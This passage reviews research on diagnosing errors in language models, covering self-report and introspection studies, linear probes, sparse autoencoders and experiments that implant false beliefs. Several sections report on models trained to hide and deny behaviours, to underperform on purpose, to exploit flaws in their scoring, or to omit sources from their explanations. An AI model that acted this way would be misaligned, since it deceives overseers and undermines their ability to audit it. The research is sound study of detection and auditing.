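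### Predicting errors in particular

Someone looking for conceptual errors needs to predict a model's wrong answers, and a high gain on ordinary questions doesn't show that explanations help predict them. If a model is usually right, an observer who knows the subject can predict most of its answers by solving the questions.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found signs that language models asked to predict another model's answers attempt the task themselves. They had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that sorted short biographies by occupation. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that had seen no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour scored above 70%. They must have reproduced at least 40%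 of the classifier's errors just by attempting the task.

Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. They helped most clearly with telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which the predictors did less well on their own. Hiding the names of the categories didn't solve the problem, because the explanations that then scored best revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, which a search for gaps also requires.

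Normalized gain measures how well explanations help an observer diagnose a model's errors if the observer's baseline is to predict the correct answer every time. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 new questions wrong, so the baseline predictions are right for the other 900. The model's explanations then let the observer predict 40 of the wrong answers exactly, but also lead to 15 predictions of errors that don't occur. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, and the normalized gain is 2.5/10, or 25%. This gain is the share of errors that the observer predicted exactly, minus a penalty for false alarms. Mayne and colleagues' figures can't be read this way, because their predictors started from a different baseline and the results combine right and wrong answers.

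In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied errors and other odd behaviour in response to realistic prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min", in that order. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it gives 2 to 9.

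A second model edited the prompt and counted how often the error returned. With the original names, Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the second model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated it in only one. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the error back. Gemma had relied on what the names implied instead of working through the arithmetic, which it could evidently do when the names weren't misleading.

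That diagnosis came from experiments on Gemma, not from Gemma's own account. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write such explanations about themselves, using the investigators' findings as examples. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. Researchers can at least test specific claims. If a model's explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it, a researcher can change the names and count the errors. An explanation that the model simply misread the function may well be true, but it doesn't help predict which other functions the model will misread.

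## Whether models can report rules they have learned

An investigating model had to edit the prompt and rerun it dozens of times to find out what had misled Gemma about randomNum. Diagnosis would be much easier if a model could state the rule it follows. For example, a model that multiplies only the first term in a bracket would report this when asked, and the reader would know what to correct.

People can sometimes report on themselves in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. For a language model, it would mean having information about itself that an outsider couldn't get from its inputs and outputs.

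A correct self-report isn't enough to show privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a follow-up in which a different model read the same prompt and sentence and identified the temperature equally well, presumably because text written at a high temperature reads oddly. The usual test for privileged access is therefore whether a model can describe itself better than an equally informed outsider can.

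### Early tests

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced a test called ArticulateRules. A model receives strings of five words, with each string labeled true or false according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". It has to classify new strings and, in a separate task, state the rule in its own words. On the three rules that each model applied best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72% of the time.

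The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified over 90% of strings correctly under each of ten rules, even when they altered the strings to mislead it. It then failed to state the rule in any of the 200 cases they tried. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten rules. GPT-3 was like the children who followed a rule for the balance beam but couldn't put it into words. The test didn't require privileged access, though, because anyone could have worked out the rule from the labeled examples in the prompt.

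*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models predict their own behaviour with how well other models predict it. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own answers without giving the answers first, such as whether the next number they wrote in a sequence would be even. This training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained other models on the same facts about the model being predicted. Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama 70B's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

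The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the feature it was asked about. This would let it predict that it will answer 14/3, but wouldn't reveal the rule behind that answer. A researcher could also get the answer more easily by asking the original question.

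### Asking models about grammar

Grammar suits this kind of test because researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it anything, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences in a minimal pair, as Manna and colleagues did. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured a model's *direct preference* between the two sentences as

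direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then used eight prompts to ask the model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable. They calculated a *stated preference* from the probabilities of the possible replies in much the same way. When a prompt showed both sentences, they presented the sentences in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

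If a model can report what it has learned, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's. But models that learned from similar text will have similar preferences anyway, so a fair test must compare the model with one that is nearly identical. The study's 21 models, which had 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, therefore included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

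The models did well on grammar by both measures. But on the 294 pairs that at least 5% of the models disagreed about, the correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, so one accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the other. A model's stated preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of its near-twins or other models in the same family. The correlation with unrelated models' direct preferences was only about 0.03 lower.

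Judging grammar may need a more sophisticated kind of self-knowledge than models have. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a task closer to what models are trained to do, choosing which of two words better continues a text. They used 1,000 items each of Wikipedia text, recent news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so a model's report can't match its preference just because the model knows the answer. They still found no sign of privileged access.

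A model's sentence probabilities reflect the grammar it uses when it writes, which can differ from its answers to questions about grammar. On the disputed sentences, where one model is most likely to have a gap that others lack, its answers revealed little about its own preferences. Models with 70 billion parameters or more also scored higher when asked than on direct preferences, so someone who relied on their answers would tend to overestimate the grammar they use.

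The study has some limits. Leaving out the easy pairs reduces the variation in the data, which can lower the correlations. Sentence probabilities also depend on how common the words are, so they are an imperfect measure of grammar. The closest comparison uses one model family, because only OLMo came in versions with different random starts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and they didn't train any of the models to report on themselves.

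### Preferences that models can report

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models random preferences that the models couldn't guess from common sense. They invented a choice for each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each pair of options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total.

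The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used new choices to infer the weights the models were using, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The table shows how well different reports correlated with the weights the fine-tuned models used.

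| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

Training on correct reports also helped with preferences that nobody had installed. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for diagnosis, since nobody installs the gaps that arise in ordinary training. But a model could use common sense both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to describe that choice, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't check whether an outsider could have guessed the same weights.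 They also leave open whether the models introspect, because fine-tuning on the choices might have taught them to give accurate reports as a side effect.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and followed them through training. A model can evidently follow a rule well before it can state it. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

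Smaller models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, did worse. They learned to make the right choices, but their reports correlated negatively with the weights they used, so relying on the reports would have been less accurate than guessing.

### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about what happens inside them:

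- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How does the output change when researchers replace some of the activations?
- How does the answer change when researchers remove a hint from the question?

Experiments on the model supply the right answers, so the researchers could use tens of thousands of them for training.

In the hint task, Qwen3-8B received multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". It had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Before training, it got both parts right 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half of all cases. After training, it got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same facts about Qwen.

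Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama is from a different family than Qwen, and a closer relative might have done as well as Qwen itself. When they asked about internal features, a close relative did do as well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0 for describing the same ones. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 74.1. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model, and by Song and colleagues' standard this isn't privileged access.

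Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they trained Qwen and Llama models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour. Training made both models much better at this, but each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training can therefore make a model's account of itself more accurate even when the model has no privileged access. In that case, a researcher could train a separate model to give the account just as well.

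Without such training, models asked about themselves seem to describe language models in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine tests, including one of whether they gave in to pushback. Their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, and so did other models' answers about themselves. Asking about the model itself mainly made the predictions more flattering. If the same is true of conceptual errors, a model that lists its weak points will mention the usual weaknesses of language models and play them down.

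### Adapters for self-report

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while the original weights stay fixed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a different known behaviour into each, such as adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour, and tested whether the adapter also worked on copies with behaviours that weren't in its training data.

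One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned to deny them. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, which raised both figures. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

Another model had picked up 52 habits by learning to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without, but it never mentioned the aim behind them.

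The adapter also produces many false alarms, often describing behaviours from its own training data that the model it is attached to doesn't have. When the researchers attached it to two models that underperform on purpose, 33.0% of the responses mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the responses from comparable models that don't underperform on purpose. If one model in ten underperformed on purpose, only about 19% of the responses that mentioned deliberate underperformance would be correct.

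Errors from a model's original training may be even harder to detect, because they would already be in the base model, and the adapter learns to report what fine-tuning has added to it. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours added by fine-tuning, 22% and 26% of the responses described them correctly. When the behaviours were already in the base model before the adapter was trained, only 8% and 10% did.

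In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts and treat the average difference as a representation of the new behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answers questions about itself. A further training condition keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, since the model might otherwise start performing it.

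They compared the two methods on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions five times.

| Average over the eight models | Introspection adapter | Task-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report in five tries | 39% | 66% |
| Responses that described a behaviour the model didn't have | 59% | 29% |

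The introspection adapter's accuracy varied widely between models. It gave a correct report on every question about a model that inserted French phrases into its replies, but on none about a model that sometimes switched to French entirely. For the second model, nearly all of the adapter's responses confidently described some other behaviour.

The task-specific method needs the fine-tuning data, so an investigator could look for the error there instead. Kutsyk and Zieliński argue that the reports reflect what the model has learned, not just what is in the data. They trained adapters for five stages in the fine-tuning of the model that switched to French. At the stages where the model had seen some of the data but had barely learned to switch, at most 8% of questions got a correct report. Once it had mostly learned to switch, over 50% did. But the method can't easily help with an error whose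 source in the training data is unknown.

### Whether a diagnostician needs introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*. In second-order computation, the model represents something about its own internal states and isn't merely affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate, but it wouldn't be introspecting in this sense.

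Singh and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, a model saw sentences about people's actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", with labels that researchers had calculated from the model's own activations. The model predicted the labels of new sentences well. But the labels also largely matched whether the action was wrong, which anyone could judge from the sentence. To remove this overlap, Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before using them to train the probe that calculated labels from activations. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

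In another version, the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted these labels as well as the model did, so the model didn't need privileged access to succeed.

Another experiment does require privileged access. Researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". As a comparison, Singh and colleagues left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in this case too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't tell the two cases apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

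By these standards, the results on random preferences don't establish introspection either. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls against guessing from the input, but the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training instead of examining how they were choosing.

A model's reports can help find gaps in its understanding even if they don't come from second-order computation. If a model reports that it multiplies only the first term in a bracket, and this predicts its answers to new equations, the report is useful whether the model examined its own workings or had stored the rule as a fact about itself. Atkinson and colleagues call a model a "correct confabulator" if its reports are accurate but don't come from the process they describe. Such a model would still be useful for diagnosis.

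The model's reports might not stay accurate. If further training corrected the rule for brackets, a stored description of the old rule might remain. Atkinson and colleagues looked for an internal sign that a model's reports and choices depend on the same weights. On a measure of this overlap, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and models with inaccurate reports averaged 0.08. But scores varied so much within each group that the measure can't show whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy.

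Privileged access isn't strictly necessary for diagnosis either, but without it there is less reason to ask the model, because an outsider could give an equally good report and researchers could choose the best outsider. Privileged access would be most valuable for errors peculiar to one model, which an outsider is least likely to guess. Researchers would still have to check reports of such errors against the model's answers to new problems. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking self-reports against experiments whenever the stakes are high.

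### Reporting a rule and recognising an error

Kutsyk and Zieliński trained one of their models to answer trivia questions falsely, for example by naming Paris as the capital of Latvia. With the adapter, it reported that on some questions it "tend[s] to say things that are not true". A language-model judge counted 420 of its 500 responses as general reports of this kind. That count is probably too high, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's decisions that a report was general. Still, some of the responses described the behaviour and identified it as wrong.

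This model had presumably learned the true capitals before the researchers trained it to give false ones. A model with a real misconception has no correct rule to compare its own with. It would state that the number outside the bracket multiplies only the first term, just as it would state any other rule of algebra. A reader who knows algebra could still diagnose the error from this report.

A model can also recognise that it makes errors without being able to report the rule behind them. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. A researcher would then know what to test but not which step goes wrong. The model might also have learned of this weakness from negative feedback on its answers, and an outsider who saw that feedback could reach the same conclusion.

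The distinction affects what a researcher should ask. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapters learn from questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" A model that treats its wrong rule as correct has no reason to mention it. Asking which rule it uses to expand a bracket would be more direct, but the model might recite the textbook rule instead. Models with trained-in mal-rules would be good for testing both questions, since researchers know which rule a correct report should state.

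Recognizing a wrong rule matters more when the reader knows no more about the subject than the model does. Such a reader could get an accurate report of a wrong rule and not notice the mistake.

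## Probing, and a comparison of methods on implanted false beliefs

If a model can't reliably report the rule it follows, researchers can try to read the rule from its activations. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, which makes a prediction from a weighted sum of the activations.

### How a linear probe works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built a truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B from 200 true and false statements about how to categorise things. It is true, for example, that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a company, and false that it was a plant. Building a probe like this takes four steps:

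1. The researchers run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, at the end of the statement. In this model, that gives a list of 8,192 numbers, h.
2. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results (written w·h) and adds a constant, b. It then converts the total into a probability that the statement is true: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
3. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
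4. The researchers fix the weights and test the probe on topics that weren't in its training data.

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

The test on new topics is essential because a probe with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labels for 200 statements, even random ones. Researchers also have to choose a layer, since a property can be easy to read at one layer and unreadable at another. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a common method of training a separate probe for every layer and keeping the one that does best on questions reserved for that choice.

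A truth probe can reveal a misconception by classifying a false statement as true. If it gives "the number outside the bracket multiplies only the first term" a high probability of being true, the model may have that misconception. But the probe might also not work on algebra, so the researcher should check that it classifies other statements about brackets correctly. Somebody also has to write down the wrong rule before the probe can test for it.

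### Information the model doesn't use

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as swapping which piece of software had been built and which had been tested. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its activations got 90% right, even on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

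The researchers found that the model had information about which arguments were valid, but lost most of it at the last step, when it chose an answer. Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible word a score. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but "yes" always scored higher than "no", so the answers alone didn't show that the model could tell them apart. When the researchers required a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The main fault was in how the model turned scores into answers, which more teaching about logic would not have addressed.

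A version with 4 billion parameters got 93% of the answers right without help, which left less for a probe to add. A probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 82 questions this model got wrong. The probe's overall accuracy was 95%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions the model got right. It could help researchers decide which answers to check, but they would still need to check them.

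### Reading the wrong property

A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by removing the premises, which makes it impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows from them. The probe still had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 when the premises were included. The AUC is the chance that the probe rates a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. Many of the edited conclusions must have been implausible on their own.

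How much the probe's score depended on the premises varied with the type of edit. When an edit swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so it must have been using something about the logic in those cases. When the researchers had simply negated the conclusion, it scored 0.93 even without the premises.

The problem was worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with a score of 0.95 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.82 for a probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which are visible in the text without examining the model's internals.

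Researchers have two main remedies for these weaknesses. One is the *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also predicted random labels with 95% accuracy, the first result would be poor evidence that the activations represent grammar.

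A control task can show that a probe is too good at memorising, but not that it is detecting plausibility instead of logic. Testing for the second problem requires a comparison like the one without premises, or examples that differ only in the property of interest.

The other remedy is a *causal intervention*, which tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers shift the activations along the direction that the probe associates with truth, then check whether the model's answer changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that such shifts could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. A random shift of the same size should have much less effect. Even a successful intervention isn't conclusive, because the altered activations may be unlike any that ordinary text produces.

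### Answers that models encode but don't give

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* if its activations can be used to rank right answers above wrong ones more accurately than its outputs can. On factual questions, ranking by activations did about 40% better in relative terms. In extreme cases, ranking by activations put the right answer first, but the model almost never wrote it, even after many attempts. Repeated questioning would suggest that the model had never learned the fact.

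Villuri and colleagues suspect that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output scores. That was true of their logic questions, but it can't fully explain the results on factual questions, because Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

It is easier to see where a procedure fails in arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used sums such as 327 + 471 and found that simple probes could recover both the number the model was about to write and the correct total, whether or not the two matched. When they differed, the model may have worked out the correct total and then failed to use it. But addition is simple enough that a probe might do it itself if the activations hold the two original numbers.

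*The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks for the faulty step itself. In 47 + 38, the tens digit should be 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A model that writes 7 has probably dropped the carried 1, and one that writes 9 has probably carried too much. The study infers wrong carries from wrong digits in this way, and trains probes to read the carry, the column's sum and the digit the model will write. This is the closest probing research has come to diagnosing a bug like those in pupils' subtraction. However, the study still relies on the model's answer to infer the carry, as DEBUGGY relied on pupils' answers to infer their bugs.

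Other probes predict only whether an answer will be wrong. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which a probe used the activations after a question, before the model began its answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. It did better than chance on trivia but worse on mathematics. Such a probe could help a researcher choose which answers to examine, but it wouldn't identify the wrong idea behind an error.

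### Finding weak concepts without choosing them first

For all of these probes, researchers have to decide in advance what to read. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable topic or pattern, so a language model can label them automatically.

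The method runs a model on ordinary test questions and records how strongly each feature responds to each question. It then calculates the model's average mark for each feature, giving more weight to questions where the feature is more active:

score for a feature = sum of (mark × activation) / sum of activations.

Suppose a feature's activation is 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on each of two questions it gets right. The model's overall accuracy is 67%, but its score for that feature is only 0.2.

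The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on ten public tests. The weakest features included ones for politely refusing inappropriate requests, formatting historical dates, checking palindromes and adding numbers. Several of these match known weaknesses of language models, which the researchers count as validation. But with more than 45,000 features in the dictionary, some matches would be likely anyway. The scores were stable. When the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times, a feature's score typically varied by about 0.014.

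Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the feature appears in hard questions. For example, the addition feature could score badly because difficult word problems contain plus signs. Labels can also mislead. One weak feature seemed to be about adjusting image contrast, which was odd for a text-only model, but it turned out to respond to editing scripts and tutorials.

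The method can point to an area that nobody thought to test, but it can't find a concept the model lacks, because no feature would represent that concept. It also doesn't identify what the model gets wrong about addition. To find out whether the model was dropping carries, a researcher would still need to ask it new questions or read its working.

### Implanting false beliefs on purpose

With natural errors, it is hard to say which method is right when two of them disagree. Slocum and colleagues made comparison easier by implanting 24 false facts, which fell into four groups:

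- Nine were obviously false, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law or that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).
- Five were subtler technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- Five were false accounts of events that the model's training data covered, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022.
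- Five were false accounts of events after the training data ended, so the model had nothing to contradict them.

The researchers implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. The simplest was a persuasive prompt, which they chose from 20 that Claude wrote. The second was *mechanistic editing*, which alters selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, which cost about $80 per fact. They then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

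The researchers tested how deep each belief went by asking open questions about the fact and setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake fact, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also warned the model that it had learned something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Claude judged which version of the fact each answer supported. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so the results may make the models look more decided than they were.

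Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, often changing one detail without producing a coherent belief. The other two methods got the model to use most of the false facts, but the resulting beliefs differed in how well they withstood scrutiny.

| Test | Fact given in a prompt | Fact trained in with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | Model used it | Model used it |
| Warning that it had learned something false | Belief fell sharply | Belief fell slightly |
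| Finding errors in a text that stated it | Model often rejected it | Model usually missed it |
| Debate with another model | Model often gave it up | Model usually kept it |
| Standard truth probe | Looked true | Looked true |
| Probe trained to detect implanted facts | Looked false | Looked false unless very plausible |

The obviously false facts were an exception to much of this, since both methods implanted them less successfully. The probability that the original model assigned to a false fact predicted fairly well how firmly the trained model would believe it.

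### Where the methods disagreed

One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment in 2022, when they had in fact rejected it. The prompted model stated the false result. When the researchers told it that another model with some false beliefs had written that answer, it corrected the result and added that 59% had voted against it. The model trained on documents couldn't find the error and repeated that the amendment had passed.

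The standard truth probe scored both falsehoods as true, so it didn't separate these two cases. It may have been measuring what the model was treating as true at that moment, which a prompt can change. Adding the warning about false training before taking the probe's readings made the prompted beliefs score as much less true, while the scores for beliefs from documents changed less. Part of the disagreement between probe and behaviour therefore came from testing them under different conditions.

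Two behavioural tests also gave conflicting results. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, instead of the correct quarter. But when the researchers showed the model a text stating the law and asked for criticism, it could identify the law as false.

The model's critique suggested that it understood gravity, but its answers to the problems suggested that it didn't. It seems to have kept the correct law but stopped using it by default. That is still a gap, because its grasp of the law was unstable. The case resembles the models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it, except that here researchers know where the wrong version came from.

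Asking for more reasoning didn't resolve such conflicts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the true and implanted claims partway through their reasoning at most 10% of the time.

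Challenges also have a weakness, because models are easily swayed by what they have just read. A simulated web search that returned the true account made trained models much less likely to repeat the falsehood. But a search that returned the false account also persuaded the original model, which had not been trained on the falsehood. A model that changes its answer when challenged may only be deferring to an apparent authority, so the challenge doesn't reliably show what it believed before.

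### Probes trained to catch the falsehoods

The standard probe was trained to detect truth on unrelated statements. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained *adversarial probes* to separate implanted falsehoods from everything else. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested whether it could tell true statements from false ones on the remaining topic.

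These probes classified most of the falsehoods as false. They missed all of the false events dated after the original training data ended, and three of the five dated before. So no single direction in the activations reliably separated the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

The probes may have caught some falsehoods for reasons other than the model secretly disbelieving them. When the researchers examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it responded to falsity but also relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for whether something was normal or surprising. The training documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting a trace of their style, which a model's natural errors would not have.

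### Why implanted errors may be too easy to find

The same quirk helped the models report on themselves. When Slocum and colleagues asked trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. However, in separate tests, the models mentioned the implanted topic about equally often whether the researchers told them their recent training had included something false or something true, so the topic was prominent in the models, but they weren't recognising it as an error.

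Activations can also reveal the topic of a false belief without researchers having to ask a suitable question. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied five of these false facts and found that training on them biased a model's activations towards the implanted information. Slocum and colleagues could see this bias even when the model was reading unrelated web pages. Training on fewer documents, or mixing in ordinary text, reduced the bias but could also weaken the belief. An error picked up gradually from varied text would probably leave a fainter trace, and researchers would have no earlier copy of the model for comparison.

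Researchers know which belief they tried to implant, but not whether the model holds it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that they have to check this with the same methods they would use on any other belief. If a probe fails to find the implanted fact, either the probe is poor or the training didn't work. For example, it is unclear what the right probe reading would have been for the inverse-cube model.

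### Beliefs set by a prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe a false fact in its prompt as deeply as one it had learned from training documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each fact placed in a special tag before its document. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

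These beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary document training. The model gave them up more often when the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. As in the earlier study, the beliefs looked stronger in the model's behaviour on tasks than in its behaviour under pressure.

Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens* instead of a truth probe. The lens translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely, and they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among them. A false fact in the prompt produced many of these words in the original model, but in the trained model it produced no more than a true fact did. The lens therefore did not detect the weakness that push-back exposed.

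It also conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding that falsehoods in a prompt look true to a standard probe. Several differences might explain this. Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model and chose their most persuasive prompts. For the original model, the lens also read text written by another model, because the original wouldn't assert the falsehood itself. Still, two ways of reading activations can evidently give different results in similar situations.

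A final round of training rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, including in its written reasoning. Measured belief rose, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that training against a measure makes the measure harder to trust. The training also made the model's explanations less informative to readers, because the original model usually said when it had taken a fact from the prompt and the training taught it to leave that out.

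### From false facts to wrong rules

These experiments test facts more than concepts. "Cakes bake at 450°F" is a single statement, and a reader who knows about baking will spot the error as soon as the model repeats it. A mal-rule gives a different wrong answer to each problem, and a model might follow it without stating it. Of the implanted beliefs, the inverse-cube law is the closest to a concept, since it is a formula that affects every problem about gravity.

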